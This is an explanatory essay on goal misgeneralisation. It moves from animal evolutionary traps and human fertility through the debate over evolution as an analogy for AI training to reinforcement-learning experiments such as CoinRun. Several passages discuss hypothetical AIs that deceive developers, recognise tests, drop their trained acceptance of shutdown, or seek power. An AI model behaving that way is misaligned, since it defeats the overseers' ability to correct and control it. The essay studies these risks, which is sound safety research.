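A bird rewarded only for eating found about one worm in its life. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, so it got stuck and stopped exploring. Wandering at random worked far better. The best reward weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, which kept the bird moving through all the corridors, and it ate about 375 times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating. If we inferred the more successful bird's goal from its reward, we would conclude that it mainly liked novelty and cared much less about food.

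The main limit in that experiment was memory, but in another it was the agent's short life. The agent had to find two boxes, open one and eat the food inside before the food escaped. In one version the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The best reward penalised the agent by 0.05 for most steps when it was hungry, but by only 0.01 when a box was just opening. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, so it was ready when the food arrived. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

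According to Singh and colleagues, a simple reward for fitness would also lead to the fittest behaviour if an agent had a long enough life, a stable environment and a learning method that was certain to find the best policy. They quote two economists, Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do strictly better if it simply wanted as many descendants as possible. Without that understanding, an agent does better if it values eating and sex for themselves. So a proxy can make up for an agent's limitations, but only while it leads to the right results. For example, the agent with the boxes would have kept opening them even if food had never arrived.

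### Beetles, bottles and asphalt

Animals rely on evolved cues to decide what to eat, where to live and when to breed. When people suddenly alter an environment, a cue that used to lead to a good outcome may lead to a bad one, and animals that still follow it survive or reproduce less well. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) call this an evolutionary trap, or an ecological trap if the decision is about habitat. In the terms used for trained agents, the altered environment contains many distinguishing situations.

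An artificial object can attract an animal more strongly than the real thing. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, called such objects supernormal stimuli. An oystercatcher, for example, will try to sit on a giant model egg instead of its own. Oystercatchers had presumably never met eggs of that size, so a preference for larger eggs did no harm and selection did not limit it. This resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which a measure that normally tracks a goal stops tracking it outside the usual range.

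Males of the Australian beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* look for females with a shiny brown surface. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported males trying to mate with beer bottles, and suggested that the glass's colour and the light reflected from its small bumps attracted them. They had first noticed this by a roadside. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts that they then placed four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. One stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals. In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, the researchers recalled ants dragging beetles away and leaving pieces of them around the more attractive bottles.

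The interview also gives a possible reason why the males are so undiscriminating. Producing sperm takes little effort, so a male can tolerate an occasional mistake, whereas reproduction takes a female much more effort. In the past, a rule of accepting anything large, brown and shiny probably did males little harm. However, the test put out bottles without any females beside them, so it showed that bottles attract males but not that males prefer them to females.

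Mayflies are a more carefully tested case. They find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, meaning light whose waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal direction. In *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) found that asphalt reflects the same kind of light. Robertson and Hutto describe the study's field experiments, in which mayflies chose between surfaces. A road polarises light so evenly that it can attract mayflies much more strongly than a pond or stream does. The mayflies lay their eggs on the road, and all the eggs die.

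According to Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge*, lamps shining on the bridge's road surface produced light like that from the river below, and mayflies dropped their eggs on the road instead. The article also reports that adults live for only 24 to 48 hours and that females die as they release their eggs, so a mayfly can't learn from this mistake.

Robertson and Hutto set out three requirements for showing that a habitat is an ecological trap. The animals must prefer it to another habitat, or like both equally. Researchers must measure survival or reproduction in each habitat, and the animals must do worse in the one they prefer or like equally well. Only five studies that Robertson and Hutto reviewed met all three requirements:

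| Animal | Habitat it chose | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayflies | Asphalt over water | All the eggs died | Strong |
| Dragonflies | Oil slicks over water | The adults stuck to the oil and died | Strong |
| Indigo buntings | Woodland with more artificial edge | Fewer young, presumably because predators also like edges | Strong |
| Blackcaps | Planted black locust trees over natural forest | Predators took more nests | Weak |
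| Chestnut-collared longspurs | Non-native vegetation as readily as native | Predators took more nests and chicks grew more slowly | Weak |

The cue can stop predicting the outcome in different ways. Asphalt gives off a stronger version of the cue. The non-native habitat seemed as attractive to the longspurs as the native one but was worse for raising chicks. Cutting new forest edges made a place both more attractive to buntings and more dangerous for them.

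A mayfly may not have a goal at all. "If the light is horizontally polarised, lay eggs" describes its behaviour about as briefly as "it wants to lay eggs on polarising surfaces", so the mayfly is a borderline case like the thermostat. These traps are strong evidence that evolved rules of behaviour can fail outside the conditions that shaped them, but weaker evidence about animals that plan, of which humans are the best studied.

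### Human drives and human fertility

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy. These children later showed no sexual interest in one another, probably because people lose sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with during their first years. Among hunter-gatherers, this mechanism was a good way to avoid inbreeding because early companions were often close relatives. In the kibbutz, the same mechanism ruled out suitable partners.

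Some biologists would look for a present benefit instead. Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the variety of behaviour within a species might come from applying one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances. Someone who took this approach would ask how avoiding childhood companions increases fitness in the kibbutz, and might suggest that strangers are easier to deceive. Tooby and Cosmides object that researchers can always construct such an explanation by adding further assumptions.

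Fertility is a better test because researchers can count descendants. For most of human history, sexual desire led to children fairly reliably. Contraception allows people to satisfy the desire without having children, and in many rich countries women now have fewer than two children on average. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would donate to every sperm bank that would accept him, and very few men do.

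Small families might still increase fitness in the long run, though. Parents with two children can spend more on each than parents with six. If the two children grow up richer and have larger families, the parents could end up with more great-grandchildren.

Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this idea in 2012 with records of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. People who had fewer children, and people of higher social position, had more socially and economically successful descendants across four generations. Having few children helped most in families that were already well off. But it did not lead to more descendants later. Having fewer children strongly predicted having fewer descendants in the long term.

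These results suggest that Swedish parents were pursuing their children's success at the expense of their own fitness. In earlier societies the two may have gone together, since wealthier families could keep more of their children alive. The study can't show what the parents wanted, and it covers one rich country during a period of low child mortality. The expected gain in descendants did not appear over the generations the researchers could follow, though wealth might still protect a family line in some future disaster.

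The human case differs from the mayfly's because people know how reproduction works and use that knowledge to have sex without conceiving. This is much closer to goal misgeneralisation as Langosco and Shah's teams define it, in which capable agents use their skills for something other than what selection favoured. It is a failure only in terms of genetic fitness, and the people involved may be getting what they want. Even in genetic terms, the result is mixed. Since the 1920s the human population has grown from about 2 billion to more than 8 billion, mainly because fewer people die young. The same drives, combined with modern medicine and farming, have produced far more copies of human genes than ever existed before.

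### How often evolved proxies fail

The science writer Zimmer (2013), in *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps*, reports that Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih reviewed 445 studies of evolutionary traps in 2013 and found that 86 per cent of severe traps combined danger with increased attraction. We can learn from this what bad traps tend to look like, but not how often species fall into them, because the review started from studies of traps. To estimate that rate, we would also need to know how many species met new conditions and coped. The 445 studies would suggest that traps are very common if biologists had checked 500 species, but rare if they had checked 50,000.

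Some reported traps may not be traps either. Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap, or that other authors cited as showing one. Only eight had a reasonable measure of what the animals preferred. Another 18 relied on how many animals or nests a habitat contained, but a poor habitat can be crowded because dominant animals have driven the others out of a better one. As we have seen, five papers met all the requirements, and two of those were unreplicated. Many of the other papers were not designed to test for a trap, so the low number doesn't mean that the research was bad. Robertson and Hutto concluded that traps are "either rare in nature, are difficult to detect, or both". Their review ended in 2005, and *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (Robertson and Chalfoun, 2016) describes traps as increasingly common.

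Striking cases are probably over-reported, because a beetle on a beer bottle makes a more memorable photograph than a beetle that finds a female. But other failures are easy to miss. Swearer, Morris and colleagues (2021) point out that few studies have looked for traps in the sea. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* notes that animals also make the opposite mistake of avoiding safe places that look dangerous, which leaves an observer with nothing to see. And if a trap has already wiped out a population, there may be no animals left to study.

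Many species avoid traps or escape from them, for several reasons. Zimmer reports that Robertson, Rehage and Sih predict a trap is more likely to work if it closely resembles a cue that was reliable in the past, especially one that was harmful to ignore. Much of what people build may not resemble any such cue for a given species. Some animals also learn from a bad experience. A Cuban tree frog in a Florida garden swallowed a Christmas light, presumably taking it for a glowing insect, but eventually spat it out and was unharmed. Small changes to the environment can also help. For example, a thin white border around a solar panel is enough to stop it attracting aquatic insects.

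Populations can also evolve out of a trap. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) presents a model in which rapid evolution has substantial scope to save them, which may help explain why so many species survive in landscapes that people have transformed. In the model, extinction is more likely when a habitat the animals already use deteriorates than when people add a new, misleading one. But evolution doesn't always correct a preference quickly. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) selected laboratory spider mites for their choice of host plant over ten generations. The mites continued to choose cucumber over tomato, even though cucumber had become the worse choice.

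The best evidence that biologists understand the mechanism is that people can use it to trap animals deliberately. If we know which cue an animal follows, we can often work out how to mislead it. Robertson and colleagues (2017) reviewed evolutionary traps for pests and invasive species and judged them effective and highly specific to their targets.

We can't infer from this how often a different selection process, such as gradient descent, would produce proxies that fail. Even an exact failure rate for animals would depend on how long they live, what they can learn and how quickly people change their surroundings. In the experiments by Singh's team, a proxy's advantage depended on details like these. A bird that considered which corridors it had already checked when planning might have done very well with a reward for worms alone.

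## Does the lesson of evolution carry over to gradient descent?

Many writers on AI risk treat human beings as a warning about AI training. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever increased inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The humans it produced can reason and plan, but they mostly want other things, such as good food, sex, friendship and art.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection, because it keeps whatever scores well and no one enters a goal directly.
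4. Training a capable AI on some measure will therefore probably produce an AI that wants something else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a strong version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Evolution selected humans for fitness, an exact and simple criterion, yet people don't explicitly pursue it. He adds that humans are the only known case of an outer selection process producing general intelligence. By his rough dating, human behaviour still served fitness as late as the start of farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human abilities. Contraception and much other new technology arrived in quick succession near the end of that rise, and many of the conditions that had tied human drives to reproduction stopped holding at about the same time.

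Nate Soares, also of MIRI, expects a similar break in AI, which he calls a sharp left turn. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some AI system will become highly skilled far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that whatever made it behave well will not carry over. He draws the comparison with human evolution. Apes ate because they were hungry, and they couldn't have reasoned about their genes. Humans can reason about their genes, but they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms.

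Skills should carry over better than goals because a false belief leads to failed predictions whatever the agent wants, so many kinds of training push an agent towards accurate thinking. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that has matched the intended one in every case so far. A later essay, *Sharp Left Turn*, stresses that the claim is about this kind of mechanism, not just an observation that skills have generalised better than good behaviour.

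*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, 2022) makes a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that people regularly give up fitness for other things. Soares asks whether you would let somebody replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with mechanical reasoning that served your genes better, or agree to die so that something else could use your atoms to spread your genes. The strong claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that we care about fitness, the future would not be very good. Soares finds this clear too, but accepts that it is more open to argument.

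The human case is only one example, and how much we can learn from it depends on how surprising it is. Suppose we initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that selection processes in general produce capable agents with very different goals from the selection criterion. If they do, the human outcome was certain. If they don't, but that outcome still had a 10 per cent chance, observing it raises our estimate to 91 per cent. If peculiarities of evolution gave it a 90 per cent chance anyway, our estimate rises only to 53 per cent. Most objections to the argument are reasons to think the second calculation is closer to the truth.

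### What natural selection was selecting for

One objection is that fitness was never a target. Biologists usually work with relative fitness, which compares a genotype (a particular set of genes) with the most successful one in the population. If one genotype multiplies by 1.2 each generation and another by 1.5, their relative fitnesses are 0.8 and 1. These figures measure how strongly selection favours one genotype over another, not something that all organisms are getting better at. In bacteria, for example, selection may favour making a toxin at one time and not making it at another. Training AlphaGo like this would mean rewarding it for winning at Go, then for losing, then for winning again.

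Selection also acted only on what our ancestors did, not on what they wanted. On this view, evolution had no goal for humans to abandon. AI designers, unlike evolution, can reward the same thing consistently from the start.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that the criterion for success often changes in machine learning too. When a program learns Go by playing against copies of itself, a tactic that wins early stops winning once the copies learn to answer it. Natural selection also keeps small variations that leave more descendants, much as gradient descent improves a network step by step without foresight. And the argument doesn't require evolution to have intended anything. Soares agrees that evolution cannot want things but doesn't find this reassuring, because an AI might decide that human wishes were never quite coherent either, and not care in any case.

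The weak claim still holds despite this objection, since drives that used to lead to reproduction now often don't. The strong claim is harder to defend, because if there was no single target, we can't easily say how far humans have moved from it. Many of our drives are also old. A warrior from an ancient tribe might despise office work, but he would understand wanting respect or security, and people today still understand the characters in Homer. If an AI's values changed only this much as it became more capable, its designers might be fairly happy with them.

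However, an old drive can lead to new behaviour. People have always been curious and afraid of death, but these drives only recently led them to eradicate smallpox. An observer of earlier humans could hardly have predicted this, because the drives didn't specify particular actions. People worked those out once they knew enough. An AI with similarly abstract drives could do things its designers never saw in training, even if its drives stayed the same.

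*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) makes a more technical objection about the meaning of "gene", which can refer to a unit of heredity or a stretch of DNA. If selection favoured copies of the DNA molecule, animals would fill their cells with spare copies of their genome, which would take very few resources. They don't, because selection favours the spread of inherited traits. People who want others like themselves to exist in the future therefore want something quite close to what selection favours.

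This weakens one of Soares's examples. He asks whether parents would think almost everything of value had been lost if their children replaced their genomes with silicon. Most presumably wouldn't, but if the children kept and passed on the same traits, it isn't clear that the parents would be neglecting fitness. But the objection doesn't explain why people who could easily have more children choose not to. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* itself accepts that a selection process can produce agents whose goals differ from the selection criterion, and denies only that we can conclude much more.

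### Are humans a success by evolution's standard?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that evolution succeeded with humans. He measures success by the number of copies of the genes that define a species, and humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He thinks it is a mistake to criticise how evolution achieved this, because only the score matters and people's genes can spread without people thinking about them.

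Cannell also says that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out. We haven't found any. Our own survival is weak evidence against this, because a species that had died out wouldn't be here to discuss it, but that doesn't explain the lack of ruins.

Critics in the discussion of Cannell's essay reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, not genes that increase the total. We can show the difference with a gene A that helps its carriers but harms everybody. Let p be the share of the population that carries it. Suppose the average number of surviving offspring per individual, counting each child as half for each parent, is

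non-carriers: 1.1 − 0.3p

carriers: 1.1 × (1.1 − 0.3p)

Carriers of gene A always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads. The population grows by about 10 per cent per generation while A is rare, but shrinks by 12 per cent per generation once everyone carries it. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, even though it would have made the population larger. The large number of humans therefore doesn't show that we do what selection favours.

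Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread at the expense of their carriers. His critics think selection within populations is much stronger. They also object that any search can look successful if we call its most extreme result the target.

Total population is a reasonable measure for the comparison with AI, because a designer usually cares about how much good a system does in total, not how it compares with others. By this measure, humans, who pursue proxy goals, have done well so far. That may not continue, because the people with the most control over how many children they have often choose to have few.

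Selection may eventually correct this, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. But the correction would take many generations, whereas culture and technology can change within one. Like retraining an AI, it helps only if nothing irreversible happens first.

### Can an agent want something it has no concept of?

Yudkowsky pointed out in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that before the twentieth century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness. Carlsmith treats this as an important difference between evolution and AI training. Selection couldn't have attached our ancestors' motives to a concept they didn't have. Language models, by contrast, learn early what helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty mean, because they train on an enormous amount of human writing.

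But an agent can understand a concept without caring about it. People now understand genetic fitness, and hardly anyone has adopted it as a goal. Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to stop enjoying good meals and eat only as much as reproduction requires. For the same reason, he doesn't count a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence about its goals. He notes that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't mean a more intelligent chimpanzee would be more willing than a more intelligent squirrel to give up its hunger for the sake of fitness.

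The human case shows what can happen when an agent learns a concept after its drives have formed. A language model has the concept while training is still shaping its behaviour, which is an advantage because training can then strengthen motives that use the concept. Soares argues that human values are harder to pass on than genetic fitness because they are much more complex. But if a network already represents a complex idea, training doesn't need to build it from nothing.

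The advantage isn't a guarantee, because models also learn about reward from the same text, and a faulty test can favour reward-seeking over honesty. Carlsmith thinks early knowledge of human concepts makes human-like motives more likely, but still finds it plausible that current systems have quite strange motives.

### Lifetimes, generations and training runs

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution and AI training differ greatly in structure. Selection changes genes slowly over generations, and these genes help set up the brain's reward system and how it learns. The brain then learns throughout life without further supervision from selection. Gradient descent instead adjusts the network that chooses the actions, and developers decide what data and rewards to use.

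When a child today tries ice cream and finds it rewarding, the child's reward system strengthens that behaviour and the child wants more. The child isn't misapplying a lesson learned on the savannah. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs on different data, whereas goal misgeneralisation concerns a single trained system.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution had a much harder task than AI developers do. A genome would have to ensure that an adult wanted an abstract goal regardless of upbringing, which looks practically impossible. Developers would face a similar task if they chose only a network's architecture and training settings, then let it learn from whatever it came across. They don't do this, because they can adjust the finished network directly.

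Feedback is also much more frequent and detailed in AI training than in evolution. A genome's success depends on how many descendants survive, which may not be clear for decades. A language model in pretraining receives a correction for each piece of text it predicts, and gradient descent calculates a separate adjustment for every parameter. But even perfect feedback can't distinguish between two goals that call for the same actions throughout training.

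How close the parallel is also depends on what we count as the learner. If it is the individual, each modern human is a fresh training run. If it is the whole lineage, selection produced a liking for sweet and fatty food in one environment, and this liking has different effects in another. We could also compare an AI's training to evolution, and its adaptation within a conversation to what a human learns in a lifetime. The model adjusts its behaviour during a conversation without changing its parameters, so it too has a faster kind of learning inside the slower one.

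The idea that modern humans are a fresh training run did not reassure the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He asked why we should feel better about training ever more capable systems on new data with new techniques if an agent's goals depend so heavily on the details of its data and training. Pope answers that goals have to come from somewhere, and that developers, unlike evolution, choose the data and the rewards. This is a good reason to reject a direct prediction from the human case, but it leaves open whether developers will choose well.

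### What caused the human leap in ability?

Pope also offers a different explanation for the sudden growth of human abilities. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies. Suppose that a human brain makes two learning updates per second. Over a 20-year generation that comes to

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Even if culture passes on only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, that equals about 126,000 updates for each step of genetic selection. Human abilities would then have surged once people could pass on a significant part of what they knew, even if trained minds have no general tendency to make sudden leaps.

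Pope argues that AI training has no comparable reserve of wasted learning, since developers already use most of their computing power to train large models rather than to search over millions of small ones. He compares evolution to a car company run by mad space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but the only lesson for other manufacturers is not to use landmines. Mowshowitz replied that if such a company had dominated the market, we would have learned something about whether successful builders notice obvious dangers.

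The history is also a problem, because animals have many ways besides genes to pass on information or its results. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two of the brain areas that monkeys use for hand movements, about a tenth of neurons respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. If a good channel for imitation already existed, the ability to pass on knowledge may not have been what changed. Fire, language or the start of cultural evolution itself could have mattered more.

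Imitation usually shows how to do something but not why it works, so speech may still have made an enormous difference. But nobody knows enough about why human abilities grew so quickly to rule out some general lesson. For the same reason, we can't be confident that an AI's abilities will grow as quickly.

Mowshowitz also thought that AI development might repeat the cultural step. AIs can help train other AIs and look for new data to learn from, much as people teach their children and write things down. Pope accepts that these processes vaguely resemble human culture and could cause very rapid progress, but he expects a smaller jump than the human one, and one that researchers can study as it happens. He also thinks broader skills will require broader training data, as they did for humans, and sees no reason to expect those skills to arrive just when every method of alignment fails.

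### Correcting bad behaviour before it spreads

Unlike natural selection, AI developers can look ahead. They can test a system in unusual situations and change the training if they dislike the results. Soares acknowledges that people therefore have a better chance than natural selection did, but he doesn't think current proposals make enough use of this ability.

Soares imagines developers who train an AI in many games and simulated worlds. It follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answers moral questions well. The developers conclude that alignment is easy. The AI then becomes much more capable and realises that being shut down would prevent it from achieving almost any of its goals. Soares expects it to lose its trained habit of accepting shutdown, while the training that made its beliefs more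 accurate continues to work.

Pope expects alignment methods to survive much better than this. He lists eight methods and eleven advances in AI capability, and he doesn't expect a catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. For instance, switching to a different network architecture might mean adjusting the settings for training on human feedback, but it shouldn't make the method useless. He notes that the researchers behind these advances weren't trying to keep the older methods working. This is reasonable evidence about the kind of progress he lists, but weaker evidence about a system that can do something dangerous for the first time.

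Yudkowsky focuses on problems that developers can't see in advance. An AI that could deceive its developers might hide any problems that appeared later. If we knew only that deception appeared about as early as the average problem, we should expect around half of all problems to appear after it. Some may appear only when the AI really could defeat its developers. Developers can simulate that opportunity, but he expects training on the simulation to produce superficial fixes that fail when the opportunity is real.

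The figure of one half comes from an assumption about timing, so we can't use it to estimate how many such problems there are. But the basic difficulty is real. Foresight gives developers a large advantage over evolution when a bad behaviour is visible or when they can create a realistic test for it. It helps much less with a schemer that recognises tests, or with a situation that no one has thought of.

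### A parallel with the whole field of AI research

Perhaps we should compare evolution with AI research as a whole instead of with gradient descent. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, distinguishes two ways of developing brain-like AI. In one, an outer search discovers everything, including the agent's learning algorithm. The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" come from this approach. In the other, people write the learning algorithm and the reward function, and the AI learns from them much as a person learns during a lifetime.

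Researchers then correspond to evolution, because they design the reward system, and training corresponds to a human lifetime. People don't simply want whatever would produce the most reward in their brains, nor do they simply want to spread their genes. Similarly, an AI might want neither the reward it receives in training nor what its designers hoped to achieve with that reward.

Human lifetimes also provide more encouraging examples. People come to love particular friends and places that no gene could have specified, so a reward system combined with experience can produce goals about things in the outside world. Yudkowsky accepts that this partly happened in humans, but says nobody knows how to make it happen on purpose. The human reward system also came from a very long period of selection, and it still doesn't make everyone kind.

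Byrnes compares the two sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) and finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in an improved version of the analogy. He also presents the claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities, which is the opposite of Soares's view. He suggests that the two sides are partly assuming different amounts of autonomy and supervision, which helps explain much of the disagreement. If people check an AI's work as it learns, they can correct bad aims as well as false beliefs. If it learns by itself, failed experiments will still correct its beliefs, but there may be nothing to correct its aims. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic, though he describes some approaches that might work.

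We also no longer have to rely on analogies alone. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which helps us predict the toll of the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the current Russo-Ukrainian war this way, because we have direct evidence about it. Similarly, the evolution argument may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, but researchers can now train AIs and see how they behave in new situations.

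Yudkowsky had already objected that such evidence doesn't come from cases where an outer process produced a general intelligence. This objection gets weaker as AI systems become more general, but it still partly applies to the most dangerous situations, because no one has yet observed how an AI behaves when it knows it could overpower humanity. Carlsmith adds that people who treat strange AI behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases in which AIs behave well in unfamiliar situations.

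### Which purposes require the right goal?

Belrose and Pope were right that natural selection and gradient descent both face the easier problem of producing the right behaviour only in the situations that actually arise. An ancestor who wanted descendants had no advantage over one who wanted sex and loved children, if both left the same number of descendants. Likewise, training does not favour one goal over another if both lead a network to earn the same reward. The people who use the network may still need more from it than the behaviour that training rewards, and how much more depends on what they want it to do.

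The most demanding purpose is what Yudkowsky calls a Sovereign, an AI that people could trust to shape the whole future without accepting correction. It would need to want exactly what people would want if they had thought everything through. Small errors could matter enormously, because the AI would be very powerful and nobody could stop it. Building a Sovereign therefore requires completing the harder task, which Yudkowsky considers far beyond what anyone could achieve at the first attempt.

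Carlsmith agrees that current methods aren't good enough to build a Sovereign, but he doesn't think anyone should be trying to build one. He would rather have corrigible AIs, which follow instructions safely and don't resist being shut down or retrained. He thinks such an AI can be safe even if its motives are somewhat strange, and compares it to a program that recognises pictures of cats. These programs make mistakes that no human would make, especially on pictures altered to fool them, but they can still be reliable enough on ordinary new pictures. Asking for the most cat-like picture possible would be a much stricter test of whether the program had learned our concept of a cat.

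Carlsmith then imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. Schmonesty is a proxy goal, but it does no harm if it also matches honesty whenever a lie would be dangerous. Two honest people may disagree about a bizarre hypothetical case, and we could still trust both in an unusual real one. He also thinks honesty works more like a filter than like something to maximise. An honest person rules out lying and then chooses between the remaining options for other reasons.

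This is easier than getting every goal right, but still harder than behaving well in likely situations, because developers can't safely offer the AI the dangerous options in training. When stakes are low and the reward is sound, good behaviour in likely situations may be enough, as long as developers keep retraining the AI.

Yudkowsky doubts that corrigibility would last in a very capable AI, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. In his view, training an AI to accept shutdown is like teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold for the training examples, but it would conflict with everything else the system had learned. Carlsmith takes seriously the related problem that an AI that is pursuing a goal and forbidden to lie may find a way to gain power without lying. Strengthening the prohibition doesn't fully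 solve this, and could make the AI too cautious to be useful.

He replies that an AI can treat obedience as a rule for each action rather than an outcome to maximise. It can check whether an action follows its instructions and refuse if it doesn't, even when refusing means that it will be shut down and follow no more instructions. Many people treat promises or a rule against lying this way. However, the AI may also have instructions to achieve something over several years, and the harder it works towards that, the more often the rule will get in its way.

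Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI with many strange preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it could always use more resources. Carlsmith replies that wanting more power isn't enough to make an AI try to seize it, because the attempt might fail or require actions that the AI strongly dislikes. A slight wish for more resources would be enough only if taking over had almost no downside for the AI.

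Developers can limit what an AI can do, which makes it less free and reduces the number of untested situations in which its motives have to be right. That becomes harder as AIs become more capable. Carlsmith, who announced in the same essay that he was about to join Anthropic, is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that strange motives could be safe enough. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than humans, and if developers ever have to do so, he wants them to stop as soon as they can.

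## Experiments with agents trained in games and simulated worlds

In most experiments on proxy goals in small artificial worlds, two goals require the same actions throughout all or almost all of training. The experimenters then change something so that the goals require different actions.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually passing the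 coin on the way.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the team worked out how often such an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the coin slightly more often than that, so it may have been weakly attracted to the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

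"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" would both explain this behaviour. Langosco's team tested which fits better by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time, so "run to the right" is the better description.

The same agent also contained a second proxy. Its network had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow, and training used the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. These estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been, and fell after the agent passed through. They did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. Although both parts had trained on the same rewards, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, so a developer who looked only at the critic would have been wrong about where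 the agent would go.

### Corners, colours and keys

The same team trained an agent to steer a simulated mouse through mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway.

In another maze experiment, the reward was a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so the agent could not find it by learning a fixed position. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It had apparently learned to seek yellow things more than lines. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines, because the reward in training fitted "yellow" and "line" equally well.

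The coin and the corner went together only because the experimenters put them together, whereas an agent needs a key to open each chest. In this experiment the agent received reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so only half the keys were useful. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

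This resembles the evolved drives for food and sex, which were also means to something else. A means is often an easy proxy to learn because the agent comes across it sooner and more often than the end it serves.

### A misleading partner

Shah and colleagues tested an agent that other researchers had built to learn by watching. The agent had to visit five coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world with obstacles, in an order that changed each time. It gained reward for a correct visit and lost it for a wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and following the partner was quicker than finding the order by trial and error. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also had to remember the route.

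Shah's team then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it despite the penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it could have detected the problem. But following the partner had been correct during training, so training did little to teach the agent to stop.

When the team instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck. This failure of capability hurt its score much less, because an agent that does nothing useful usually scores about zero, while one that skilfully follows a bad guide keeps losing points.

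This case is somewhat better evidence about ordinary training than the coin experiment, because the agent's designers did not set out to produce the failure. But the testers invented the misleading partner and made it wrong every time.

### Shields, trees and changes the agent makes itself

In the experiments described so far, the researchers changed the environment between training and testing. Shah and colleagues also built two small environments in which the agent's own actions caused the change.

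One experiment uses a grid with apples, shields and five monsters. An apple is worth 1 point, and a monster that catches the agent takes 1 away. If the agent has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best plan is therefore to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once there are none. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, which is rarely long enough to destroy all the monsters, and then let it play for 200 steps. It often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting useless shields when it could have been collecting apples.

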